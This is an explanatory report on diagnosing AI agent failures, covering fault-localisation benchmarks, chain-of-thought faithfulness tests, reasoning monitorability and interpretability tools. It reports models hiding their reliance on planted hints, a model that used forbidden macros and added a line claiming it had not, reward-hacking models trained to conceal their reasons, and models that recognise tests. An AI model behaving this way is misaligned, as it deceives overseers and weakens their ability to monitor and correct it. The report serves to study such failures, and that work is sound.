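Who&When includes 126 runs by agents that an algorithm assembled, each with at most ten steps. The other 58 runs come from Magentic-One, a hand-built team of five agents, and have between 5 and 130 steps. The table gives the share of runs for which GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, identified the exact step at fault.

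| Method | Short runs, correct answer given | Short runs, answer withheld | Magentic-One runs, answer given | Magentic-One runs, answer withheld |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random guess | 19.1% | 19.1% | 4.2% | 4.2% |
| All at once | 12.5% | 13.5% | 5.3% | 3.5% |
| Step by step | 25.5% | 15.3% | 7.0% | 8.8% |
| Binary search | 24.0% | 16.6% | 6.9% | 6.9% |

When they weren't given the correct answer, all three methods did worse than random guessing on the short runs. In the longest runs, with 93 steps or more, all three scored close to zero. The judges were better at naming the responsible agent. GPT-4o, reading the whole transcript at once, named the right agent in 51–55% of runs, compared with 12–29% for random guessing.

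Scores are higher if near misses count. Given the whole transcript at once, the judge picked a step within five of the correct one in 43.1% of the Magentic-One runs. But in a run of thirty steps, a random guess would be that close a third of the time.

More careful reading also uses more tokens. On the Magentic-One runs, reading the whole transcript at once used about 17,000 tokens per run, and reading it step by step used about 88,000. A combination of the two, which first named one agent as the source of the fault and then searched only that agent's steps, used 149,000 tokens and found the right step 12.3% of the time.

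Later work has improved on these results. AgentScope, a tool by Bi and colleagues, first summarizes each step's purpose, action and result in a structured form. It then asks a model separate yes-or-no questions, such as whether the action fits the stated purpose, and a judge chooses among the steps that failed a check. Its accuracy ranged from 25.4% to 77.8% on the short runs in Who&When and from 22.4% to 34.5% on the Magentic-One runs. The best result on the Magentic-One runs in the 2025 paper was 13.8%, from OpenAI's o1. Newer models account for some of the progress but probably not all of it, since the best model that Bi and colleagues tested without this structure, GPT-5.1, reached only 18.15% on their datasets.

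Barke and colleagues report that AgentRx is more accurate at locating the critical step than the method of Zhang and colleagues, with an average relative gain of 75%. In three of their four groups of runs, accuracy rose from 18.8% to 42.7%, from 64.3% to 82.5% and from 32.6% to 61.5%, gains of 18 to 29 percentage points. They also compare AgentRx with a plain judge, which is more informative because the judge read the same transcripts and list of failure types, but without any constraints. The chance rates below are for a run of median length.

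| Source of the runs | Runs | Median steps | Chance | Plain judge | Best version of AgentRx |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| τ-bench (simulated retail service) | 39 | 36 | 2.8% | 29.9% | 42.7% |
| Flash (diagnosis of cloud incidents) | 42 | 3 | 33% | 80.2% | 82.5% |
| Magentic-One | 44 | 33 | 3.0% | 32.6% | 36.4% |
| Two earlier collections | 45 | 10 | 10% | 51.9% | 61.5% |

The constraints helped clearly on τ-bench and somewhat on the earlier collections. The differences on Flash and Magentic-One are small, and the last column favours AgentRx because it shows the best of several versions in each row. The best version on Flash used only a checklist of questions about each type of failure, without the constraints. The high scores on Flash are also largely due to its short runs.

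Agents in τ-bench handle orders and returns, so its runs resemble the printer case most closely. Annotators blamed a third of its failures on an incomplete request from the user. In a breakdown by failure type, the judge identified none of these failures correctly, with or without the constraints. A shop that relied on the judge's diagnoses would keep adjusting the agent instead of having it ask the customer another question.

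Constraints can also mislead the judge. In one Magentic-One run, an agent wrongly assumed it had downloaded a PDF and planned accordingly. AgentRx pointed instead to a later consequence of that error, a safety filter that blocked the run at step 51. The violation was real, so an operator who checked the evidence would have found nothing wrong with it.

### Finding every error in a trace

In TRAIL, the judge should report every error in a run, and a run contains 5.7 errors on average. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the strongest model that Deshpande and colleagues tested in 2025, got both the location and the type of an error right only 11% of the time.

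*Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents* (Madvil, Dym and colleagues, 2026) reports much higher scores from judging each span separately. A model rates every model call and tool call from 1 to 5 on questions such as whether the output follows the instructions, and a span fails if a rating falls below a threshold. Further ratings cover the whole run, because some faults, such as repeating the same search, show up only across several spans. The team used GPT-5.4 both to judge spans this way and to judge the whole trace at once. TRAIL's traces come from tasks in GAIA (research questions) and SWE-bench (software repairs).

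| Measure | Whole trace at once | Span by span |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GAIA: reported spans that contain an error | 29.2% | 82.3% |
| GAIA: reported errors with the right place and type | 14.6% | 61.6% |
| SWE-bench: reported spans that contain an error | 7.0% | 86.0% |
| SWE-bench: reported errors with the right place and type | 1.4% | 63.8% |

Madvil and colleagues conclude that the evaluation method, rather than the model's ability, is the bottleneck. They work for Deepchecks, which developed the method, and their measures favor it by counting only the errors that a judge reports, so a judge isn't penalized for missing an error. Across all of TRAIL, 575 of 1,987 spans contain an error, so someone who flagged a span at random would be right about 29% of the time.

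They also report an F1 score for the types of error, which does fall when a judge misses some. Judging span by span raised this score from 0.434 to 0.547 on GAIA and from 0.504 to 0.698 on SWE-bench. These gains are worthwhile but much smaller than the threefold and twelvefold improvements in locating errors. The long traces are still the best argument for the method, since 22.6% of the SWE-bench traces didn't fit into GPT-5.4's context.

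A judge that sees only one span at a time could easily miss the fault in the printer case. At step 9, the agent's context says that order A is the duplicate, and the agent cancels order A. The cancellation follows from that context, so the judge would have little reason to fail the span.

### Whether a diagnosis helps with the repair

People diagnose a failure mainly to fix something, so it is worth testing whether a diagnosis leads to better repairs. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents that write programs for robots and other machines, reports two such tests whose results seem to contradict each other.

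The favourable result comes from *REFLECT* (Liu, Bahety and Song, 2023). They converted a simulated household robot's camera images, sounds and other records into a text summary and asked GPT-4 to explain what went wrong. A planner then had to complete the task from the state the robot left it in. After execution failures, such as dropping a pot, 79.1% of the planner's corrections succeeded with the explanation and 41.9% without it. These percentages are consistent with 34 and 18 successes out of 43. After planning failures, such as turning on the wrong burner, the figures were 80.7% with the explanation and 56.1% without it.

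However, more accurate explanations did not always lead to more successful corrections. A simplified version of the system that used only the robot's surroundings at the end of each subgoal explained 76.7% of the execution failures correctly, and 51.2% of its corrections succeeded. Another version, which asked for the explanation in a single question, explained only 46.5% correctly, but 60.5% of its corrections succeeded.

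Aphale and Singh (2026) ran the less favourable test in *Rethinking Self-Repair in Code-as-Policy Agents*. A small model, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, wrote programs for a simulated robot arm to lift or stack cubes. After each failure, simple rules assigned one of 14 labels, such as "grasped but not lifted", and added a fixed instruction for that label to the next prompt. The simulator then reset the scene and the model wrote a new program. All conditions started from the same 252 failures.

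| Added to the prompt before each retry | Failures recovered within five retries |
| --- | --- |
| Nothing | 68.3% |
| The instruction for the failure that had occurred | 85.3% |
| Instructions from other runs of the same task, chosen for a different failure where possible | 86.1% |
| One fixed instruction for each task | 86.1% |

The instructions helped, but matching them to the failure made no detectable difference. Aphale and Singh don't call the matched and mismatched instructions equivalent, because the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from −6.3 to +4.8 percentage points. The labels were also too coarse to test a diagnosis as specific as "the summary at step 6 dropped the date". The results suggest that much of the benefit came from general advice about the task. A fixed prompt with such advice raised success on the first attempt, before there was any failure to diagnose,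 from 19.3% to 36.9%, although the prompt's wording also changed in other ways.

Unsuitable instructions made recovery less frequent in a task where the arm had to hold a nut by its rim. The standard instruction was to grasp the centre, and the model recovered from 82.5% of its failures with the instructions and from 97.5% without them.

*Try Again, Don't Look Back* (2026) reports a related result for ordinary programming. Small code models did no detectably better when told how their program had failed than when told only that it was wrong. They did better when they started again from the original prompt, apparently because seeing the failed attempt kept their next one close to it. Aphale and Singh found something similar when they showed their model its failed program and asked for an edit. It recovered from only 21.4% of the failures, although the changed request may have contributed to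 the low rate.

The results are compatible if the value of a diagnosis depends on where the repair starts. The planner in *REFLECT* had to continue from the failed state, so it needed to be told that the pot was on the floor. The code-writing model started afresh each time, so general advice was enough. *REFLECT* also did not test explanations taken from other failures, so it is unclear how much of its gain came from a correct diagnosis. In the printer case, the advice "check the record's date before cancelling" would protect future customers whichever step an annotator blames. But to reinstate the lost order, the shop has to know that the agent cancelled A.

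Stronger models may get more out of detailed feedback. Li and colleagues describe an experiment in which Claude Opus 5 revised robot programs after reading reports of earlier attempts. Reports organised by the robot's skills led to 52% success on new trials, compared with 25% for a single report per attempt. In another study they cite, an agent controlling a simulated flying robot succeeded in 75% of trials when it could write small programs to test a suspected cause, compared with 48.3% when it had only execution traces. The agent could change something and see what happened, roughly as an engineer does with a checkpoint. None of the transcript benchmarks let a judge do this.

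### Failures that nobody has labelled

In most of these benchmarks, the judge is told that the run failed, but an operator often doesn't know this. The shop's run ended with a report of success, so nobody would have given its transcript to a judge unless they already suspected a problem. Who&When and AgentRx contain no successful runs, so they can't be used to measure how often a judge would blame a harmless step in a run that went well.

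The labelled runs are also easier than average in at least one way. Zhang and colleagues annotated only 30 of Magentic-One's runs on GAIA because the long logs took too much work. Barke and colleagues tried AgentRx on 1,022 runs without marked critical steps, and it produced a step, a category and evidence for every one. It can therefore process unfamiliar logs, but nobody knows how many of those diagnoses were right.

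Patterns across many runs may be more reliable than individual diagnoses. All three of Zhang and colleagues' methods correctly identified the agent responsible for the most failures in Magentic-One, even though they usually named the wrong step. *What Resolve Rate Hides* (Shu, Chong and colleagues, 2026) uses no fault labels. Its tool, TraceProbe, sorts every action of a coding agent into one of nine types and uses fixed rules to find patterns such as repeated searches or a missing final test. Across 2,500 runs on SWE-bench, repeated searching was the most stable sign of difficulty. The choice of file to edit revealed little, because failed runs often opened the right file and went wrong inside it. An engineer can use TraceProbe to choose which runs to read first, but Shu and colleagues say explicitly that it doesn't establish the root cause of a single run.

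None of these benchmarks measured what happens when an operator receives the output. Barke and colleagues' annotators needed about 20 minutes for a τ-bench run, and AgentRx identified the right step in 42.7% of these runs. Suppose an operator takes 5 minutes to check a suggestion, stops if it is right and otherwise starts from scratch. The average time would be roughly 5 + 0.573 × 20, or about 16.5 minutes, which is a modest saving. The saving disappears if checking takes much longer, and the estimate assumes that operators always recognise a wrong suggestion.

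## Experiments on reasoning text and activations as evidence of cause

The benchmarks test whether a judge can find the step where a run went wrong. An operator also wants to know why the agent took that step. The transcript often seems to explain this, because the agent wrote down its reasons before acting. The activations may hold better evidence, but they are lists of numbers that nobody can read directly. Researchers can test both kinds of evidence by changing the prompt, the reasoning or the activations and checking whether the model's behavior changes.

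### From a written reason to a cause

Suppose the printer agent wrote at step 9, "Order A is the duplicate, so I will cancel it." An operator would naturally conclude that it cancelled A because its context named A as the duplicate. This conclusion needs two assumptions:

- The written reason made a difference. If the summary had named B, the agent would have cancelled B.
- The agent left out nothing important. It might, for example, tend to cancel whichever order comes first in a list and then write a reason that fits.

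Researchers test the first assumption by altering the reasoning text. *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) describes 2023 experiments in which Lanham and colleagues cut models' reasoning short or inserted mistakes into it. The models could still reach the correct answer, so some of the text was evidently unnecessary. But a model might notice an inserted mistake and correct it without comment, in which case it did use the text. The paper also cites an objection by Parcalabescu and Frank, who argue that such tests measure whether a model's outputs are consistent with each other, not how the model works internally.

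### Planting a hint

To test the second assumption, researchers plant a cause themselves and check whether the model mentions it. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, did this with 12 openly available reasoning models and 498 multiple-choice questions:

1. The model answers a question without a hint and chooses, say, B.
2. It answers the same question with a hint that points to a wrong answer, say C. One hint claims that a Stanford professor believes the answer is C, and another that the model itself chose C in an earlier conversation.
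3. If the answer changes to C, Young counts the hint as the cause.
4. A second model reads the reasoning and judges whether the first model acknowledged relying on the hint.

The faithfulness rate is the share of answer-changing hints that the model acknowledged. Chen and colleagues at Anthropic ran a similar test in 2025. Young reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in only 25% of cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. When reinforcement learning taught models to exploit hints for reward, they mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

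Young's own acknowledgement rates are much higher, averaging 69.7% and ranging from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. But this is weak evidence that newer models are more faithful, because DeepSeek-R1 also did much better in Young's test, at 74.8%. Young used more explicit hints and a broader definition of acknowledgement, and the company serving DeepSeek-R1 may have updated it.

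The choice of judge also makes a large difference. Young scored the same 10,276 cases in two ways.

| What the hint refers to | Acknowledged, according to Claude Sonnet 4 | Acknowledged, according to a keyword search and three other models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The model's own earlier answer | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A professor's opinion | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| An answer key in the question's metadata | 69.9% | 60.4% |
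| The answer an automatic grader expects | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| An answer key obtained without permission | 79.4% | 88.4% |
| All five | 69.7% | 82.6% |

The keyword search accepted any phrase such as "the professor believes", while Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the reasoning depended on the hint. A model that mentions the professor, appears to work out the answer independently and then agrees with the professor would pass the keyword search but could fail Claude's check. Young had no human labels to show which method was more accurate.

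Young also ran each question only once without a hint. Thinking Machines found that even at temperature zero, a model's answer can change with the load on the server. Some answers may therefore have changed by chance, in which case the hint had no influence for the model to acknowledge. Running each question several times with and without each hint would reduce this problem.

An operator can use these rates to judge how much it means when the reasoning does not mention a suspected cause. Suppose the operator gives the suspicion a 50% chance of being right, and the reasoning never mentions causes that had no effect. If the reasoning mentions real causes 69.7% of the time, the omission lowers the probability to 0.303/1.303, or 23%. If it mentions them 35.5% of the time, the omission lowers the probability only to 39%. The 35.5% rate is for hints about the model's own earlier answer, which is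 the closest of the five to the printer case, where the agent relied on a summary of its earlier conclusions.

The final message is usually even less informative. In a rougher keyword count, Young found an acknowledgement in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, the figures were 93.0% and 0.0%. Young suggests the models suppress the acknowledgement. A simpler explanation is that the prompt asked them to select one answer, so they had little reason to explain it. Either way, an operator who keeps only the final messages would lose most of this evidence.

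Planted hints are artificial, but models can also be unfaithful without them. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) tested models on standard benchmarks with no hints added. One sign of unfaithfulness is giving the same answer to two contradictory questions and supporting it with different reasoning each time. Models trained to reason at length were more faithful than others, but not entirely.

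### Shorter reasoning in GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's *Safety overview* for GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) acknowledged that the model was less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Monitorability is how well a monitor, here another model, can work out what a model did or why from the record it leaves. It is a more practical standard than faithfulness because reasoning can omit a great deal and still contain the fact the monitor needs.

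OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes the tests. In some, the experimenters planted a hint and the monitor had to decide whether the hint had changed the model's answer. In others, the monitor had to work out how the model had solved a problem, or whether it had cheated on a coding task. The score, which OpenAI calls g-mean², depends on the share of real cases the monitor detects and the share of other cases it correctly leaves unflagged. The term ordinarily means the product of the two rates. By that definition, rates of 0.9 and 0.8 give a score of 0.72, and a monitor that flags everything scores zero.

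Monitors that read only the reasoning did worse on Astra than on Sol at most lengths of reasoning, mainly because Astra wrote less and more often wrote nothing or almost nothing. The gap narrowed for longer reasoning and largely closed in three of the tests. But in a test about destructive actions and another about health questions that included a patient's opinion, Astra remained harder to monitor even when its reasoning was as long as Sol's. The planted change shifted Astra's answers, but its reasoning gave a justification that looked independent of the change, which is the kind of omission Young's test is meant to detect.

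Monitors that read only actions and final outputs did better on Astra than on Sol. In the patient-opinion test, Astra's final answers mentioned the opinion more often, so the final answer was sometimes better evidence than the reasoning, contrary to Young's general pattern. Monitors that read the whole record still generally did worse on Astra. Some of the differences between the models came from the tests. For example, the monitor and the grader disagreed about which file operation needed the user's consent.

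OpenAI also measured how well models follow instructions about the form of their reasoning, such as using only lowercase letters. When the reasoning was 750 to 1,250 tokens long, Astra succeeded 60.9% of the time, Sol 16.1% and the older GPT-5.5 Thinking 1.7%. Astra could also do many more tasks than earlier models without writing any reasoning. Both results weaken reasoning text as evidence of what caused an answer, because text that a model can control and often doesn't need is less likely to be a by-product of how it reached the answer.

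Astra uses looped Transformers, which pass activations through the same layers several times and so can do more computation before writing a token. The safety experts Fortune (2026) interviewed were less worried about Astra than about other companies extending the technique until no readable reasoning was left. OpenAI is fairly confident that the architecture did not cause the increase in Astra's control over its reasoning, but it is still looking for the cause. It is also studying alternatives to reading the reasoning, including monitoring activations.

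### How a tool turns activations into words

An investigator who has the weights and the exact prompt can usually recompute the activations by replaying the run. Several kinds of tools can then convert the activations into a form an operator can read.

A probe estimates one property of a model's internal state from its activations. To build a probe that detects whether a model treats a record as out of date, a researcher collects activations from many passages about old and current records and labels each one. A program then finds weights w and a constant b that make the weighted sum w·h + b high for activations h from passages about old records and low for those about current records. The formula 1/(1 + e^−(w·h + b)) converts the sum into a probability. For example, if an activation had only three numbers, h = (2, −1, 0.5), with w = (0.8, −0.5, 1) and b = −1, the sum would be 1.6 and the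 probability 0.83. An operator would see "83% likely that the model treats this record as out of date". Even if that is right, the model may not have used the information when it acted.

A sparse autoencoder doesn't need a question in advance. It is a small neural network that learns to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few features:

h ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Each d is a fixed direction (a list of numbers as long as h), and each f is the strength of that feature in this activation. There may be millions of features, but training keeps nearly all the strengths at zero for any given token. A person or another model then names each feature after reading the passages where it is strongest. For example, OpenAI found a feature in GPT-4o that it named the "misaligned persona". *Methodological disaster zone*, a critical commentary on Stanford University's website, argues that training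 these networks is more art than science and cites a finding that they do worse than simple baselines on the AxBench benchmark.

The newest tools are language models trained to describe activations in sentences. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, built one that answers questions about activations. The oracle is a copy of the target model, trained further on about a million examples with known answers, such as whether a film review was positive or which words came just before the activation. Researchers write a question with a placeholder for each activation they want to examine, then scale the activations and add them to the oracle's own activations at the placeholders. The oracle then writes an answer.

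An operator who doesn't know what to ask may prefer a natural language autoencoder. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues at Anthropic developed this method in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026). One model describes an activation in a short text, and a second model tries to rebuild the activation from that text alone. Training rewards both models for reducing the reconstruction error. The team scores reconstruction as 1 minus the ratio of the error to the variance of the activations, so always guessing the average scores 0 and perfect reconstruction scores 1. Their autoencoders scored 0.6 to 0.8.

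The table shows invented outputs that an operator might read about step 3 of the printer run, where the agent received Monday's record.

| Tool | What someone has to supply | Possible output |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Probe | Labelled examples of one property | Treats the record as out of date: 12% |
| Sparse autoencoder | Names for the features | Strongest features: order records, duplicates, printers |
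| Activation oracle | A question, such as whether the model doubts the record | "No" |
| Natural language autoencoder | Only the activation | A paragraph about a customer-service search for a duplicate order |

### Tracing bad answers to a feature

Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, used a sparse autoencoder to investigate two misbehaving models at OpenAI. They had trained one to give inaccurate health information, after which it misbehaved on other subjects too. The other sometimes endorsed a user's beliefs when it shouldn't have. They collected pairs of good and bad answers to the same prompts, 35 pairs for the first model and 148 for the second.

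They wanted to know how much less likely a bad answer would become if a given feature returned to its average strength. An exact answer requires a separate run for each feature, and their autoencoder typically has two million. They therefore estimated the effect as

δ = −g(a − ā)

where a is the activation's component along the feature's direction, ā is the average of that component over many prompts, and g is the gradient, the rate at which the loss on the bad answer changes as the component increases. The loss is the negative logarithm of the answer's probability. Suppose a = 3, ā = 1 and g = −0.2. Then δ = 0.4, and resetting the feature would multiply the probability of the bad answer by about e^−0.4, or 0.67.

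They subtracted the same estimate for the good answer, so that features promoting both answers equally would cancel out. They then averaged the differences over all the pairs. The estimate can be poor if the gradient changes much between a and ā, so they tested the 100 highest-ranked features by steering, which means adding or removing a feature while the model runs. Many of these features reduced the bad behaviour in the faulty model or induced it in a healthy one. Features chosen only because their strength differed between the faulty and healthy models were less effective.

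The same feature ranked first for both models. Strengthening it increased misaligned answers by 53% and undesirable endorsements by 40%, more than any other feature the researchers tested. What the feature represents was less clear. GPT-5 described the passages that activated it most as political argument, but described the answers produced by strengthening the feature as provocative and incendiary. The researchers named the feature "provocative". A label based only on the passages would have given an operator little idea of the feature's effect.

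This is good evidence that the feature can cause both kinds of bad answer, but it is less informative about the original fault. In the health case, the researchers already knew the fault was in the training data, and the feature is a step between that data and the behaviour. The method also needs good and bad answers to the same prompt, so it would not work on a failure that happens every time.

### Odd behaviour in Claude models

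Before releasing Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic tried activation oracles, sparse-autoencoder features and attribution graphs as practical tools, according to the model's February 2026 system card. An attribution graph estimates how much each feature contributes to later features and to the output. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe two of the investigations, in which they also used natural language autoencoders.

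In the first case, early versions of the model sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The descriptions of the activations referred to the user as a native Russian speaker well before the answer began, and even before the prompt mentioned vodka, the most obvious cue. This led the team to suspect that some training examples had prompts translated into English but answers left in the original language. They searched the training data and found such examples. This is the most persuasive diagnosis in the study because it led to a defect that engineers could confirm and remove.

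In the second, the model had to use a tool for a calculation whose correct result was 491, but the testers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the discrepancy. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out the answer before calling the tool. An attribution graph supported this, with a feature for numbers ending in 91 outweighing one for numbers ending in 92. The descriptions also mentioned deception, but only at the token where the model gave the answer. The team took this to mean that the model had registered the discrepancy, not that it had planned to deceive. Someone who read only that description could easily have concluded that the deception was planned.

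Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview describes a third case. During training, the model had to complete a task without macros (small reusable pieces of code). It used one anyway and added a line of code stating that it had not. The descriptions of its activations referred to misleading a grader, which the model did not mention in its output.

The descriptions are often wrong about details. Given a text about Korean historical records, the autoencoder named a chronicle that the text did not mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that false claims were common and did not become rarer with training. General themes were more reliable than names and quotations, and claims that recurred over several tokens were more reliable than those that appeared once. The researchers also deleted claims one at a time to see whether the second model could still rebuild the activation.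 On average, deleting a true claim worsened the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the effect was too noisy to use for verifying any single claim.

All these checks concern claims about the input text, which an operator can compare with the transcript. The claims that matter most for diagnosis, such as that a model "suspected a trick", are the hardest to check because nobody can look them up in the same way.

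### Editing the explanation

Researchers can test a claim about a model's internal state by changing that state. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Opus 4.6 the first line of a rhyming couplet about a carrot, and the description of the activation at the end of the line mentioned a rabbit. They changed "rabbit" to "mouse" throughout the description, along with related words, and rebuilt an activation from both the original and the edited description. They then added the difference between the two to the model's real activation. The model stopped ending the couplet with "rabbit" and most often chose "mouse" or "house". But the steering worked only about half the time, and some of the resulting lines were odd.

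A weakness of this test is that adding an activation related to "mouse" could make the model more likely to write the word even if it had never planned the rhyme. In another experiment that avoids this problem, the user asked for an odd number, but the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even ones. Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The team changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description and steered the model at a single token using the difference between the two versions. The model then gave odd numbers more often than when they steered it in a random direction. The edit did not mention odd numbers, so the description had probably captured something the model used to choose its answer.

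The random direction is an essential control because any large enough disturbance might change an answer. It serves the same purpose as the irrelevant date in the printer replay.

### Planted secrets and planted faults

Researchers can also train a model to have a known secret or fault, then check whether a tool reveals it. Karvonen and colleagues tested the activation oracle on models that other researchers had trained to keep secrets. In one task, each of 20 models gave hints about a secret word but never said it. The oracle found the word in 21% of attempts, compared with 4% for the best earlier tool that looked inside the model. In another task, the model followed an encoded instruction without revealing it, and the oracle scored 59%, compared with 52% for the best earlier tool of that kind. On one of the three secret-keeping tasks, a method that used only the model's text did better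 than the oracle.

An accuracy of 21% is impressive for a secret the model never wrote down, but an operator would receive about four wrong words for every right one, with nothing to indicate which was right. Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that the oracle often guesses wrongly and was not trained to express uncertainty. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their own oracles, simply rephrasing the question raised or lowered the scores by about 10%.

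*Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) points out that an oracle can also get the right answer by reconstructing the surrounding text from the activation and answering from that. At step 9 of the printer run, it could recover the words "order A is the duplicate" and report that the model believed them. The operator would learn nothing beyond what was already in the prompt. To rule out this shortcut, Karvonen and colleagues also tested oracles on facts that never appeared in the text, which a model had learned about fictional people in training. When the prompt gave only a person's name, the oracles recovered about 14% of the facts from the open models and 35% from Claude Haiku 3.5.

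The most realistic planted fault is in a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that Anthropic trained to exploit errors in reward models, the programs that score answers during training. Its training data included an invented research paper listing 52 such errors, and further training taught it to exploit 47 of them and conceal the reason. It developed dozens of odd habits, including, according to Anthropic, putting chocolate in every recipe and asking for tips. An investigating agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.6 had to find the habits and their common cause.

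With a natural language autoencoder, the agent could identify the cause without access to the training data, which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had not reliably seen with earlier tools. Sparse autoencoders did not reliably help. Several details make the result less general than it seems:

- The autoencoder helped the agent connect the habits to their cause but did not significantly increase the number of habits it found.
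- When the agent could search only the documents used in the first stage of training, it often found the invented paper almost at once, and the autoencoder added nothing. When it could search all the training data, it looked mostly in the data from the later stages, and the autoencoder did improve its success rate.
- The team examined a layer where earlier research had already located a feature for errors in reward models. An autoencoder trained on a later layer never mentioned reward models. An operator with an unknown fault wouldn't know which layer to choose.

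### Finding a fault in live use

At the start of most of these investigations, the researchers already knew which answers were bad, which transcript to examine and often which token. In the printer case, however, nobody noticed a failure until the order was gone.

Anthropic has tried using activations to choose which transcripts to read. According to *White-Box Interpretability*, a summary of the Mythos Preview system card, an automated process flagged training transcripts in which a feature was in the top 1% of its range. In one, a feature labelled "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing" was active as the model proposed emptying files instead of deleting them. The label describes the passages that activate the feature and is not evidence that the model felt guilt. If a threshold like this selected the top 1% of transcripts for each feature, 10,000 runs would produce 100 flags per feature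 whether or not anything was wrong.

Sampling only part of a transcript can miss what the operator is looking for. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used descriptions of 50 random tokens per transcript to detect whether Opus 4.6 recognised that it was in a test. The method detected this in more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations. In seven of those evaluations, the model never wrote that it was being tested. But in a test about blackmail, the method flagged fewer transcripts than simply reading the model's text did, because 50 tokens were a small sample of responses thousands of tokens long. It also flagged 2 of 50 ordinary coding sessions, both conversations about designing evaluations.

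The experiments measure accuracy, success rates and changes in behaviour, not how much time an operator saves. Simpler methods may also be good enough. Karvonen and colleagues found that their oracle could detect when a model was making something up, but a simple prompt could too. The printer shop rents its model, so an operator there could not use any tool that needs the activations.

Even the model's developer could not have found the printer shop's compaction fault in the activations at step 9. The summary had dropped Monday's date, so the model no longer had it, and an accurate description of the activations would only have confirmed that the model treated order A as the duplicate. The activations at step 3, when the date was still in the context, might be more useful. They could help show whether the model had registered that the record was two days old and continued anyway, or had never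 taken the date into account.

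## Experiments on dashboards and debugging interfaces

Most operators work from a screen of logs, traces and transcripts, and few see a model's activations. The design of that screen affects whether they find a fault and how quickly. The table lists what a diagnostic display must let them do.

| What the operator needs to do | In the printer case |
| --- | --- |
| Notice that something is wrong | See an alarm on the run that cancelled order A |
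| See events in order of time | See Monday's copy, Tuesday's change and Wednesday's cancellation on one timeline |
| Get from a summary to the original record | Open "search completed" and read the tool result with Monday's date |
| Try a change | Put the date back into the summary and resume before step 9 |

Most experiments on such displays have tested the last three. The experimenters usually told participants that the run or program had failed, so the results are a poor guide to how well a display helps people notice a failure.

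### How many alarms are real

Suppose a company's agents complete 1,000,000 runs, of which 10 fail. An alarm detects 90% of failures and goes off by mistake in 1% of successful runs. It catches 9 of the 10 failures but also goes off in about 10,000 successful runs. An operator who opens an alarm at random has a 0.09% chance of finding a real failure. At five minutes each, checking all the alarms would take 834 hours.

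In general, the share of alarms that are real is

rd / (rd + (1 − r)f)

where r is the share of runs that fail, d is the detection rate and f is the false-alarm rate. With d at 90% and f at 1%, the answer depends heavily on r.

| Failures per million runs | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 9 | 10,000 | 0.09% |
| 1,000 | 900 | 9,990 | 8.3% |
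| 10,000 | 9,000 | 9,900 | 47.6% |

In Advani's simulated customer service, 6.2% of all runs ended with a false claim of success. If this alarm were used to detect such runs, about 86% of its warnings would be real. A detector that does well on a benchmark can therefore be nearly useless in a service where failures are rare. With 10 failures per million runs, the company would have to cut the false-alarm rate from 1% to about 0.0009% for half the warnings to be real.

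An operator who has just dismissed a thousand false alarms may well dismiss the next alarm without reading it, and then the company will catch fewer than 9 of the 10 failures.

The company can rank the alarms, group them or suppress some of them. Each option saves time but can hide a real failure. Suppose, with invented figures, that the company ranks alarms by how hard the agent's actions are to undo, and that the top 200 include 6 of the 9 real failures. An operator could check those 200 in about 17 hours, but the other 3 failures would be among some 9,800 alarms that probably nobody would read.

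Ranking also needs a signal related to failure. Shu and colleagues describe two coding agents that fixed the same bug, one in 10 steps with no failed actions and the other in 49 steps with repeated failures and recoveries. A ranking by failed actions would put the second run near the top, although it succeeded.

Grouping works best when one fault sets off many alarms. If the search tool goes down and 3,000 runs raise the same alarm, the operator needs to read only a few of those runs. But the same symptom can have different causes in different runs. If a group of 250 runs contains one real failure and the rest are harmless, an operator who opens one at random has a 0.4% chance of picking the failure.

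Suppression hides every alarm that matches a rule, such as those that go off during a known network problem. Suppose the rule hides 8,000 alarms, 2 of them caused by real failures. If the company tested the rule's safety by checking 100 hidden alarms at random, the sample would have only about a 2.5% chance of including a real failure. A network problem could also have stopped the search tool from refreshing its copy, in which case the rule would hide alarms just when they were most likely to be real.

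Adding a second, independent check misses fewer failures. Suppose another program compares each flagged run with the shop's order table, and also detects 90% of failures and wrongly flags 1% of successful runs. Both checks would then flag 108 runs, including about 8 real failures, and one person could read them all in nine hours. This assumes the two checks make unrelated mistakes, whereas two judges reading the same transcript would probably miss the same failures.

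### Asking why an output appeared

Once operators know that a run failed, they have to decide where to look. In an ordinary debugger, a programmer has to guess which code is responsible before examining it. *Designing the Whyline* (Ko and Myers, 2004) describes a tool that lets programmers start from the output instead. The programmer picks a question about what did or did not happen on the screen, such as why a character did not shrink. The Whyline then works backwards through the recorded run and shows the events that caused or prevented it.

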